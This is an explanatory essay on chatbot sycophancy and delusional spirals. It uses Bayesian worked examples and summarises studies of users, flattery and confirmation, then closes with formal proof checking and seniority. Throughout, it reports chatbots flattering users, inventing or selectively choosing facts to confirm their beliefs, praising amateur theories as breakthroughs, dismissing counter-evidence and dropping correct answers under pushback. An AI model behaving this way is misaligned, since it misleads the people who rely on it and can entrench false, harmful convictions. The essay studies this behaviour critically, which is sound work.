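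Suppose, using invented numbers, that the logistics planner gives her routing formula a 10 percent chance of being right and asks a chatbot about it eight times. She assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to approve of a formula that works as one that doesn't, so she gives each approving reply a likelihood ratio of 2. Eight approvals multiply her odds by 256, from 1:9 to 256:9, making her about 97 percent sure.

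If the chatbot actually approves of 99 percent of right ideas and 95 percent of wrong ones, the likelihood ratio of an approval is 99 divided by 95, or about 1.04. If the replies are independent, eight approvals multiply the odds that the idea is right by only 1.39, which justifies a belief of about 13 percent.

| Approving replies | Planner's belief (ratio of 2) | Justified belief (ratio of 1.04) |
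|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 10% |
| 4 | 64% | 12% |
| 8 | 97% | 13% |

The planner multiplied correctly but overestimated how informative an approval is. A disapproval would have been far more informative, because this chatbot disapproves of 5 percent of wrong ideas and only 1 percent of right ones. A single disapproval would cut her belief from 10 percent to about 2 percent, and it would take 39 approvals to bring it back to 10 percent. A user who dismisses the only sceptical reply in a long conversation is therefore ignoring the most informative reply.

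Even 13 percent is too high if the replies depend on one another. Eight colleagues who read the formula separately would give eight independent opinions, but a chatbot's later replies build on its earlier ones. If its first approval guaranteed the other seven, those seven would add no evidence, and the planner's confidence should stay close to 10 percent. Starting a new chat for each question would help only partly, since the same model may make the same mistake every time.

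The approval rates in this example are invented, but feedback on student work shows a similar pattern. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) compares comments by language models with comments by instructors in higher education. More than 80 percent of the models' comments were positive, and their tone hardly changed with the student's grade, so a student could learn little about an essay's quality from how warmly a model praised it. Instructors pointed out conceptual errors in 15 percent of their comments, compared with 5 to 7 percent for the models. The models did suggest improvements in most of their comments on weak work, so the details of a reply may be more informative than its tone.

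### A user who reasons perfectly

The planner went wrong because she misjudged the chatbot, which raises the question of whether flattery could also mislead someone who never makes a mistake in reasoning. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model of such a user. She wants to know whether a claim is true, such as whether vaccines are safe, and talks to a chatbot in rounds of four steps:

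1. The user states an opinion. She chooses it at random according to her current belief, so if she is 70 percent sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70 percent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately collects a few facts that bear on the claim.
3. The chatbot picks something to tell her.
4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

In the third step, an impartial chatbot reports one of its facts at random. A sycophantic one gives whichever answer most strengthens the opinion the user has just stated, and makes something up if necessary. The probability that a given reply is sycophantic is π. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 for leading models. The chatbot supports whatever the user says in each round, rather than steering her toward a particular belief.

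In the simulations, the user began by giving each answer a 50 percent chance of being true. In each round the chatbot chose between two facts, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the true answer. A user who trusts the chatbot to be impartial should therefore give each reply a likelihood ratio of 1.5. To become at least 99 percent sure of the false answer, she has to hear 12 more replies in favour of it than in favour of the true one. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became that sure of the false answer.

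With an impartial chatbot, the user became certain of the wrong answer by bad luck in fewer than 1 in 100 conversations. This happened significantly more often even when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, it happened in half of all conversations, because nothing the user heard depended on the truth and she was as likely to become certain of the wrong answer as of the right one.

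The cause is a feedback loop. A user who happens to voice the false opinion gets support for it, which makes her slightly more likely to voice it again and get more support. To separate the loop's effect from that of the made-up facts, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users too, but the sycophantic chatbot misled significantly more at every level of π above zero.

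### Misleading with true statements

Restricting the chatbot to true facts, which is the aim of having chatbots look up and cite sources, reduced spiralling in the model but did not end it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention. Under the simulation's settings, an impartial chatbot reports a fact that favours the false answer 40 percent of the time. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot has two facts to choose from, so when the user voices the false answer, it can report a fact supporting that answer 64 percent of the time. If one of the planner's trials saved fuel and another did not, the chatbot could truthfully tell her about the first and leave out the second.

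Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar idea on people. They first showed mathematically why examples that a chatbot chooses to suit a hypothesis cannot help anyone to evaluate it. Let h be a hypothesis, d₀ the evidence a user starts with and d₁ an example from a chatbot. The user picks a hypothesis according to her current beliefs, and the chatbot produces an example that would be likely if that hypothesis were true. Averaged over many such users, belief does not change:

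average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

The group as a whole learns nothing, because the examples contain only what its members already believed. But each user keeps seeing examples that fit her hypothesis, mistakes them for independent evidence, and becomes more certain that the hypothesis is true.

In the experiment, 557 people played a version of a puzzle by psychologist Peter Wason. They saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. Most people first guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated how likely they were to be right, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence that fit the true rule.

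The chatbot chose that sequence differently for each group. For someone who had guessed "increases by two", a confirming chatbot might offer 8-10-12, which fits the guess, while a disconfirming one might offer 2-8-14, which rules it out. A third group got even numbers from a random list. The fourth group's chatbot ran the game without instructions on how to choose sequences, and the fifth group's was instructed to praise the participant's thinking.

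| Chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Praising | 11.8% | Not given |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who used the chatbot without special instructions found the rule about as rarely as those who used the confirming one, and only a fifth as often as those who saw random sequences. Their confidence rose by only 5 points, so the chatbot's larger effect was to keep them from doubting their guess. Most people who saw random sequences also failed to find the rule, but many of them at least learned that their guess was wrong.

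Some of the results are less certain. The confirming and disconfirming groups differed clearly in confidence but not significantly in how often they found the rule. About 16 percent of the people who saw random sequences gave no final rating, compared with 2 percent of the confirming group, and those who dropped out may have been unusually confused. Participants spent a median of only 5.4 minutes on a puzzle that had no personal importance to them. Still, every sequence obeyed the true rule, so the experiment shows that people can become more confident in a wrong idea without hearing anything false.

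### Users who expect flattery

Another possible remedy is to tell users that chatbots flatter. Chandra and colleagues modelled an informed user who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often it replies sycophantically (π). After each reply, she revises both her belief about the claim and her estimate of π. She became falsely certain much less often than the trusting user, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5 the risk declined, because constant agreement is easy to notice. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is harder to handle because some of its replies are informative, and a user who ignored them all would learn nothing.

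Combining the two remedies did not remove the risk either. A truthful sycophant misled informed users even more than one that made things up, probably because carefully chosen facts leave fewer signs of flattery. Chandra and colleagues compare this to Bayesian persuasion, a result in economics in which a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate even if the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

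The risk to an informed user is small, however. When a rational person who understands the chatbot accurately is 99 percent sure of something, she is wrong about one time in a hundred. So across all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, she can become falsely certain in no more than about 1 percent of conversations. Most of the spiralling in the model happens to the trusting user, who reasons perfectly but falsely assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues argue that even small increases matter when so many people use chatbots, and quote OpenAI's Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

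Real people seem to make worse use of a warning than the informed user does. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people asked a sycophantic chatbot for advice about a personal conflict. Some saw a label warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, and others saw one that also warned that its sycophancy could harm relationships and wellbeing. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot, but did not meaningfully reduce their belief that they were in the right or increase their willingness to repair the relationship. Users can't learn from a general warning which replies to discount or by how much. Brooks also carried on with ChatGPT even though he suspected at times that it was flattering him.

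The model leaves out most of the circumstances of a real episode, including colleagues, test results and the need for sleep. Its user considers one claim with two possible answers, starts undecided and gets information only from the chatbot. Most people would start far more sceptical of a claim to have solved fusion energy. Chandra and colleagues found that a more accurate starting belief made spirals rarer but did not change the overall pattern. They describe the ideal user as an upper limit on how well people can resist a sycophantic chatbot. That limit applies only to people who rely on the chatbot alone, since someone who also runs an honest trial or ignores the praise may do better.

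The user in the model also never becomes deluded in the clinical sense, because enough contrary replies would make her doubt again, however sure she is. The model can explain how someone becomes convinced of something false, but not why a person with a delusion keeps believing it despite clear contrary evidence.

### How user and chatbot influence each other

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of a feedback loop in 390,447 messages from real conversations. The messages come from essentially the same 19 users' chat logs that Moore and colleagues had catalogued, so the two studies are not independent evidence. A language model labelled 15.3 percent of the users' messages and 28.6 percent of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion.

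The researchers then estimated how each such message affected the odds that later ones would also endorse a delusion. In their statistical model, a delusional message raises those odds, the effect fades with each turn, and the effects of messages that come close together add up. They measured how quickly the effect fades by its half-life, the number of turns it takes to shrink by half.

| Influence | Immediate strength | Half-life in turns | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
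|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

Users influenced the chatbot strongly but briefly, while its influence on them was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest overall effect was the chatbot's influence on its own later messages, which on average tripled the odds that it would endorse a delusion. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has set it in motion. Because a chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones, the eight replies in the planner's conversation should not count as eight separate opinions. The finding also suggests that developers should test both whether a chatbot avoids endorsing a false belief and whether it can recover after endorsing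 one.

A version of the statistical model in which chatbots had no influence on users fitted the logs much worse. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots merely echo beliefs their users would have developed anyway, but it does not rule it out, because the method shows only that delusional messages from a chatbot help predict delusional messages from the user. Something else could produce both, such as a mania that makes the user write more excitedly as the night goes on. The labels were imperfect too. Human raters disagreed with about a third of the labels that marked a user's message as delusional. Because everyone in the sample had experienced a delusional episode, the results cannot show how often such loops start or how often they die out.

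### When sycophantic advice narrows disagreement

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that talking to a sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposite views closer together. If agreement simply pushed people further in the direction they were already leaning, it should have moved them further apart. The study's 1,500 participants each made 10 decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger or what a taxpayer would owe. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided without help, talked to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

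The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, as 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. But the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than without a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 percent had predicted that the gap would grow. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the supporting share rose to 77 percent and the gap was about the same as without a chat. Sycophancy therefore made a difference, but in the ordinary chatbot the useful information outweighed it.

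Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and subtract it. Suppose the planner expects her formula to save 8 percent on fuel, a sceptical colleague expects it to save nothing, and the chatbot's estimate without flattery would be 2 percent. The chatbot shifts its answer by 4 points in the direction each of them favours, telling the planner 6 percent and her colleague −2 percent. If both know about the shift, they correct for it and recover the 2 percent estimate. When they average that with their own views, they end up at 5 and 1 percent, so the gap between them shrinks from 8 points to 4. If they average in the chatbot's answers without correcting them, they end up at 7 and −1 percent, still 8 points apart. If the chatbot shifts its answers by 6 points and they suspect nothing, the gap grows to 10 points.

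This explanation fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than those who used it less. On questions with a correct answer, participants also made smaller errors after talking to the ordinary chatbot. But the experiment did not directly measure how much anyone discounted. Participants also became more confident in their final choices, even on questions of taste or values with no correct answer. A chat can therefore make people surer of themselves while moving them away from their first inclination.

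*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a similar result from an experiment with 1,968 people. Participants became less confident in their political views when GPT-4 tried to weaken them, but its attempts to strengthen those views had no detectable effect. This may be because people have already heard most of the arguments for their own side of a familiar debate. The inventor of a new theory of physics has heard no arguments for it yet, so his confidence can still rise a lot.

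These findings are good evidence against the claim that sycophantic chatbots generally make people more extreme. They are weaker evidence about delusional spirals, because an average can improve while a few people are seriously harmed. The decisions also involved questions the chatbot could help with, such as a tax question whose answer is in the tax tables. The theory Brooks asked about existed only in his conversation with ChatGPT, so the flattery came with hardly any real information.

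Conlon and Schwardmann also compared their ordinary chatbot with 102 other models and found its sycophancy fairly typical, though they judged the other models only by their first replies to standard messages.

### From minutes to weeks

Longer experiments have not found that confidence keeps rising over time. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot 12 times over three weeks. Those with a sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than those with a neutral one, and their certainty stayed flat or fell slightly. But the chatbot kept no memory between conversations, and no conversation lasted more than 20 turns, so each participant had at most 240 turns on a variety of topics. Brooks had about 5,000 exchanges with ChatGPT in three weeks, nearly all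 about one theory.

Over the three weeks, users of the sycophantic chatbot increasingly felt that it understood them. They also became somewhat less satisfied with their real social interactions, and almost as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. They did not spend less time with other people. But a chatbot's agreement could still protect a false belief indirectly, if it makes objections from friends or family seem tiring by comparison and therefore less welcome.

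Weeks of use can also include very little exposure to a particular message. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, these participants' views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation, and there was no clear sign of the effect building up. But 40 percent of them never encountered the subject, and the rest did so only a few times. The chatbot also opposed their views, whereas a sycophantic one would have supported them. The study shows that results from a concentrated conversation do not carry over to ordinary use, in which a subject seldom comes up, unlike in a delusional spiral,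 where one subject takes over.

In a smaller test within the same study, participants discussed social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Their views moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. If the effect of agreement fades at a similar rate, someone who returns to the same theory every night will hear new praise long before the effect of earlier praise has faded. These effects might add up or level off after the first few conversations, but no experiment has tested which.

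Experiments of this size would probably miss spirals even if they lasted long enough. If one heavy user in 10,000 developed a false conviction, a study of 1,500 such users would have an 86 percent chance of seeing no cases. Mehta and colleagues point out that researchers also cannot ethically try to make people delusional. But researchers could ask people already working on ambitious projects with a chatbot to write down each week how likely they think their idea is to be right. They could then compare the answers with the chat logs to see whether the chatbot's agreement or the user's confidence came first.

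## How grandiosity, intelligence and expertise affect susceptibility

People who hear about a delusional spiral often assume the user thought too highly of himself, wasn't clever enough to see through the flattery, or knew too little about the subject. Others argue that clever people are in more danger because they are better at defending a bad idea. Researchers have studied grandiosity and knowledge of AI in people who use chatbots. But most research on intelligence and bias is older, and its participants judged political evidence or rated their own faults, so applying the findings to a month of nightly chats is partly guesswork.

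### The grandiosity loop

Delusions in the reported cases are more often grandiose than persecutory, according to Au Yeung and colleagues. This may be partly because claims can grow in conversation with a chatbot. Suppose the logistics planner writes that her formula also seems to work for a second warehouse. The chatbot restates the point, adds that the pattern may hold for any network, and remarks that few people would have noticed it. If she accepts both the larger claim and the compliment, her next message is about "my network theory", which gives the chatbot a bigger claim to praise. When a colleague brings up the depot she counted twice, she can dismiss his objection as too narrow to affect her theory.

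That reply does the most damage because it weakens objections as evidence. Suppose she gives the theory a 50 percent chance of being right and thinks mathematicians reject 99 percent of wrong theories and 20 percent of right ones. A rejection then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.2 and should lower her confidence to 17 percent. If she decides that mathematicians cannot recognise a revolutionary idea, and so reject 99 percent of right theories too, the ratio is 1 and a rejection should leave her confidence at 50 percent. She is reasoning as logically as before, but from a flattering explanation of why people disagree with her.

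Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found the first part of this loop in everyday use. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude using software that groups and summarises similar conversations without showing researchers the originals. One group of conversations was about supposed breakthroughs in physics, mathematics, cryptography and computing. Over roughly 15 to 60 exchanges, users went from uncertainty to announcing that they had explained dark matter or settled famous mathematical questions such as the Riemann hypothesis. Claude called such work "PhD-LEVEL" and rarely challenged it. In another group, users who believed they had a cosmic identity treated each approval as independent confirmation and often cited agreement from other chatbots.

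In conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, Claude most often validated what the user already believed and seldom made things up outright. Most users built on that validation, few tested it, and in most groups the claims escalated. Severe potential appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The researchers could see only single conversations, so they could not tell who the users were or whether those users still believed the claim a week later.

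Moore and colleagues found new pseudoscientific theories in 9 of their 19 chat logs. A chatbot told one user to expect interviews, some monitoring and then, "probably", heavy recruitment. Conversations tended to last longer after a chatbot claimed grand significance for the user or the idea. Chatbots sometimes dismissed counter-evidence when it came up, so the second part of the loop can start even if the user isn't arrogant.

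*YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) compares Brooks's conversation to the familiar story of a lone inventor who makes a scientific breakthrough. In many versions, the experts scoff at first, so someone who sees himself as the inventor can take rejection as a good sign. In Brooks's case, nobody celebrated the discovery or exposed the conspiracy, and the conversation kept moving towards an ending it never reached.

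The loop can start in someone without an inflated ego. In *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), a poster about the nine interviews by Yang and colleagues, one person describes the chatbot as "planting seeds of grandiosity". Others mention a "midlife crisis" and a "shortcut to being remembered", which are ordinary wishes for recognition. A competent engineer who has gone years without recognition from managers may be as open to a chatbot's praise as a boastful one.

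### What flattery does to self-image

The best experimental evidence on grandiosity comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025). Across three experiments, 3,285 people had a short conversation with a chatbot about a divisive political issue (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*).

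| Experiment | People | Topics | Models | Chatbots compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,083 | Gun control | GPT-4o | Validating, challenging, no special instructions, and a control that talked about cats and dogs |
| 2 | 1,019 | Abortion, immigration, universal healthcare | GPT-5 | Same as in the first experiment |
| 3 | 1,183 | Political issues | GPT-5, Claude, Gemini | Validating or challenging, each with or without facts, and a control |

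In *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, Iyer (2025) reports that discussing politics with a validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised their certainty by 4.04 points, while a challenging chatbot made attitudes less extreme by 2.28 points. Participants who had talked to a validating chatbot also rated themselves further above average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy, so approval of their political opinions seems to have improved their opinion of themselves.

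These changes were small and followed one brief conversation with a chatbot that the researchers had told to validate people. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, which fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that useful information from an ordinary chatbot can outweigh its flattery. The self-ratings show that flattery can make ordinary people slightly more grandiose, but not that people who are already grandiose are easier to mislead. Testing that would require measuring people's personalities before they start using a chatbot and following them for months. Even then, developing mania could cause both the grandiosity and the long chats.

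The third experiment tested the effects of validation and facts separately. Attitudes became more extreme mainly when the chatbot gave one-sided facts, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Someone who prides herself on ignoring compliments may therefore still be swayed by one-sided facts. Participants also considered the validating chatbot unbiased and the challenging one highly biased. If users judge chatbots the same way in everyday life, they will distrust the replies most likely to correct them.

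### Does intelligence protect people?

The idea that clever people are especially good at deceiving themselves draws heavily on research into the bias blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich described common biases to volunteers, then asked how prone they and other people were to each one. Volunteers who scored higher on a college admission test and on tests of reflective thinking tended to see a bigger gap between themselves and others, though the correlations were weak (roughly 0.1 to 0.26). These volunteers do not seem to have been right about themselves, since *The smart are more biased to think they are less biased* quotes a passage saying that the more intelligent volunteers "were not actually less biased" on the tasks in the study.

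The study by West and his co-authors supports the conclusion that able people may overrate their own objectivity. Popular accounts turned this into the broader claim that smart people are more biased. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that West and his co-authors never made that claim and twice noted that most biases weaken as cognitive ability rises.

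Later studies have weakened even that. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, point out that a 2015 study by Scopelliti and others found no link with verbal test scores and a slightly smaller blind spot among people with better mathematics scores. The two earlier studies covered different kinds of bias and relied on volunteers to report their own scores, so either could be misleading. In two experiments with 1,057 people, Mandel and colleagues again found that people rated themselves as less biased than others (in the first, an average of 4.2 for themselves and 4.7 for others on a seven-point scale). But the way researchers ask the question best explained the results. Volunteers read that people in general show a bias and sensibly apply this when they rate the average person, but they have no such information about themselves.

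A second line of research examines how people defend what they already believe. Dan Kahan and colleagues showed about 1,100 Americans a table of results from an invented trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse, and of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream's users did worse, since 75 percent of them improved, compared with 84 percent of the others. This is easy to miss because 223 is the largest number in the table, and people with better numerical skills were more likely to notice it. Kahan's team gave other participants the same kind of table about gun bans and crime. The skilled participants in this group did much better when the right answer suited their politics, and they were more politically divided in their answers than the less skilled. Kahan concluded that people use their ability selectively, to reach the answer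 they want.

This result would be worrying for a professional in a delusional spiral, but it has not held up well. Replications have been mixed, and in 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, a 2013 review by Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak, had already concluded from a range of experiments that the tendency to favour evidence for one's own side has very little relation to intelligence. On that view, a brilliant person is about as likely as anyone else to be too lenient with a favourite theory.

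There is also evidence that careful thinking helps. In 2014 Viren Swami and colleagues reported that people who scored higher on analytic thinking believed less in conspiracy theories, and a 2022 meta-analysis by Yelbuz, Madan and Alper put the average correlation at about −0.19. This correlation is modest and may not carry over to delusional spirals. A sceptical reader can look up published rebuttals to someone else's conspiracy theory about a moon landing, but not to a theory they worked out with a chatbot last week.

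None of these studies involved chatbots, but Batista and Griffiths studied chatbot users. If they are right that selective examples can mislead even an unbiased person, the dispute over whether intelligent people are more biased matters less than it seems.

Skill in argument could even make matters worse. Iyer also describes SycEval, a 2025 study that challenged the answers older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave to mathematics and medical questions. Of the several kinds of rebuttal it tested, those with citations were the most likely to make a model abandon a correct answer, perhaps because they looked authoritative. Lawyers and scientists habitually cite sources when they argue, so they may be better than most people at getting a chatbot to abandon a correct answer. But SycEval did not study human users, and no one has shown that educated users get more false agreement.

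The evidence gives little reason to think that intelligent people are at higher risk, or that their intelligence will protect them.

### Working inside and outside one's field

Expertise is more likely to help than general intelligence, as long as the conversation stays within the person's field. An experienced programmer knows what a working solution looks like, can run the code, and has colleagues who will complain if it breaks. Sharma and colleagues found some potential for disempowerment, their term for distorting users' beliefs, values or actions, in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The rate was much lower in software development and in science and technology. Part of the difference is that technical questions call for fewer personal judgements. Mistakes in code are also easier to notice than a wrong theory about a spouse, because faulty code tends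 to cause an error message.

Outside their own field, people can be misled by features that usually indicate good work. In a 2012 experiment by the Swedish mathematician Kimmo Eriksson, 200 people with postgraduate degrees judged summaries of research papers, some of which included a meaningless equation he had added. On average, people rated the research more highly when the equation was included, but those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine did not. All the participants were highly educated, but only some had the relevant knowledge that protected them from this mistake.

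The study is small and predates chatbots, but the risk it points to has grown since. Eriksson had to find an equation and insert it by hand, whereas a chatbot will write 20 pages of notation on request. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that AI can make a novice's output look like an expert's. An amateur's theory of gravity used to look amateurish, which warned both its author and its readers, but it may now come with numbered lemmas, a bibliography and working software.

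Software written by the chatbot can be especially convincing. Suppose the planner, who cannot program, asks the chatbot for a simulation to test her formula. It builds the simulation from her spreadsheet, which still counts one depot twice, and the program reports a saving of 12 percent. The code runs without errors and the number matches her own, but the simulation repeats the double-counting it was supposed to catch. A programmer who had never seen her spreadsheet and started from the fuel receipts would probably have found no saving.

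People can feel like experts without having the expertise. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning reported in 2015 that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about personal finance were more likely to claim familiarity with financial terms that the researchers had made up. Seniority and success could strengthen a person's sense of expertise, and so could a chatbot that treats its user as a peer. Yang and colleagues found that users also sometimes came to see the chatbot as an ["intellectual authority"] on the subject they were exploring.

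People may be most susceptible just outside their own field. An electrical engineer can follow the equations in a chatbot's theory of gravity and mistake that for checking them, whereas a novelist would know that she could not check them. This would explain why Nicholls, who had a background in coding, could spend six months on a new way to train AI. The idea is still a guess based on a handful of cases, because nobody has compared how often spirals occur inside, near and far from people's own fields.

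### Why knowing how chatbots work may not help

Ms. A's technical knowledge did not protect her, and evidence from larger groups also suggests that such knowledge is a weak defence.

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT's help. They got about 13 right, three more than people in an earlier study without AI, but believed they had got about 17. In such tests, weak performers usually overestimate themselves and strong ones do not, but this difference disappeared when people used ChatGPT. Participants with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. A second study, with 452 people, gave similar results even though the researchers offered extra money for accurate self-assessment, according to Aalto University's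 *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

This is direct evidence about chatbot users, though the task took less than an hour and had nothing to do with delusions. The finding about technical knowledge also has another possible explanation. Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy with a questionnaire, and people who rate their knowledge of AI generously may also rate their test results generously. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) supports this explanation. A lesson in AI literacy improved how students used a language model in a science task, but students' ratings of their own AI literacy did not predict how well they used it. Training may therefore help even if feeling knowledgeable does not, but the paper also cites an earlier study in which a short lesson failed to reduce reliance on ChatGPT's wrong answers.

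General knowledge about chatbots, like a warning label, applies equally to every reply, so it doesn't help a person tell which replies are wrong. A software engineer who knows that models predict text still has to decide whether a particular proof is correct, because models produce correct and incorrect proofs in the same way. Knowing that the adviser is a machine doesn't seem to help either. In the experiments on personal conflicts by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, telling participants that a response came from an AI did not reduce its effect, according to The Decoder.

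Technical users also have more ways to reassure themselves. They can tell the chatbot to be harsh, ask it to act as a peer reviewer in a second window, or give the theory to a rival company's model. These steps are better than nothing, and a fresh chat with a neutral question helped Brooks. But if the user pastes in the first chatbot's enthusiastic summary, the second starts from the same premise, and its agreement adds little. Yang and colleagues interviewed one person who tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral itself.

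Specific knowledge of the chatbot is more useful. A user who has given it ten ideas she knows to be bad, and seen it praise nine, has a rough idea of how unreliable its praise is, but very few people have tried this.

### When the discovery could be real

AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics and computer science, so outsiders can no longer dismiss as absurd a claim to have solved a famous problem with a chatbot, as they could until recently. Someone who announces an AI-assisted discovery may be right, and relatives who answer that chatbots cannot do such things are wrong and will lose the argument.

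These successes should change the starting odds much more than they change the value of a chatbot's praise as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an amateur's AI-assisted proof of a famous conjecture once had a one-in-a-million chance of being correct and now has a one-in-10,000 chance. If the chatbot approves of nearly everything, as in the planner's case, its approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.04 and raises the chance only to about one in 9,600. The proof is still almost certainly wrong, though it is about a hundred times more likely to be correct than before.

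Excitement, obsession and solitude don't distinguish real discoveries from false ones either, since many real ones involved all three. A test that wrong ideas almost always fail can tell them apart. In mathematics, the strictest such test is a machine-checked proof. The author writes the definitions, the claim and every step of the argument in the formal language of a program such as Lean, and a small core of the program verifies that each step follows from the ones before it. The program rejects the proof if even one step is false, however long or elegant the argument is.

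This method can confirm that a proof is sound, but its main gap is that people still have to check whether the formal statement is the one they care about. In late 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof for number 124 on a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Lean accepted the proof, so the reasoning was sound. Mathematicians then compared the formal statement with Erdős's papers and noticed that it was easier than another version he had posed, which the proof did not settle. Both checks took place in public, and the result was real but smaller than the first announcement suggested.

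Lean could not have checked Brooks's chronoarithmics, because neither Brooks nor ChatGPT ever precisely defined the new properties that numbers were supposed to acquire over time. A chatbot could still produce a file that looks like a proof by assuming the conclusion as an extra axiom or leaving a gap that Lean flags only with a warning. A reviewer would therefore run the file on a separate computer and have Lean list every assumption the proof depends on.

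In the earlier example, suppose half of all correct ideas pass both Lean and an outside reading of the statement, while only 1 wrong idea in 100,000 does. Passing both would then have a likelihood ratio of 50,000 and raise the chance that an idea is correct from 1 in 10,000 to about 83 percent, which no realistic amount of praise from the chatbot could do.

Some claims allow a simpler test that needs no mathematical training. RSA, a common form of encryption, depends on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number. Anyone who claims to have broken it can ask a security specialist for such a number and send back the two primes, which the specialist can quickly check by multiplying them. The number has to come from outside the conversation, because a chatbot could choose two primes and multiply them itself without breaking any encryption.

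Outside mathematics, the nearest equivalent is replication by someone with no stake in the result. The planner could write down in advance how much fuel her formula should save next month and what result would make her give it up. The dispatcher would then choose which trucks follow it and read the meters. Weather and traffic also affect fuel use, so one good month would justify a longer trial but not yet a patent application.

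Outside review is the slowest of these checks, and silence from experts is weak evidence because they ignore most letters from strangers, whether the ideas are good or bad. Formal proofs and public tests help honest amateurs here. A mathematician may never open a 400-page manuscript, but she can run a short Lean file and read its main statement in a few minutes.

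## How seniority changes the risk

Chatbots flatter senior people about as much as anyone else, but senior people may have fewer people around them who will contradict the flattery, and they have more power to act on it. Most research on how power affects judgement predates chatbots. The newer studies and press reports mainly concern poor business decisions, which are not the same as delusions.

### How rank could alter the loop

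Suppose the logistics planner with the faulty routing formula becomes her company's chief operating officer. As a planner, she had to persuade someone else before any routes changed, and that person might have noticed that she had counted one depot twice. Now she can order the whole company to use the formula immediately. She can also tell regional managers to calculate their savings with her spreadsheet, and their reports will seem to confirm the formula because they all repeat her error.

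Her staff's silence may mislead her too. Suppose she gives the formula a 10 percent chance of working and shows it to three managers, none of whom objects. If each manager would object to 80 percent of bad formulas and 10 percent of good ones, their silence should raise her confidence to about 91 percent. But if they are afraid of her and would each object to only 10 percent of bad formulas and 5 percent of good ones, it should raise her confidence only to about 12 percent. A boss who doesn't know how afraid her staff are can't tell how much their silence should change her confidence.

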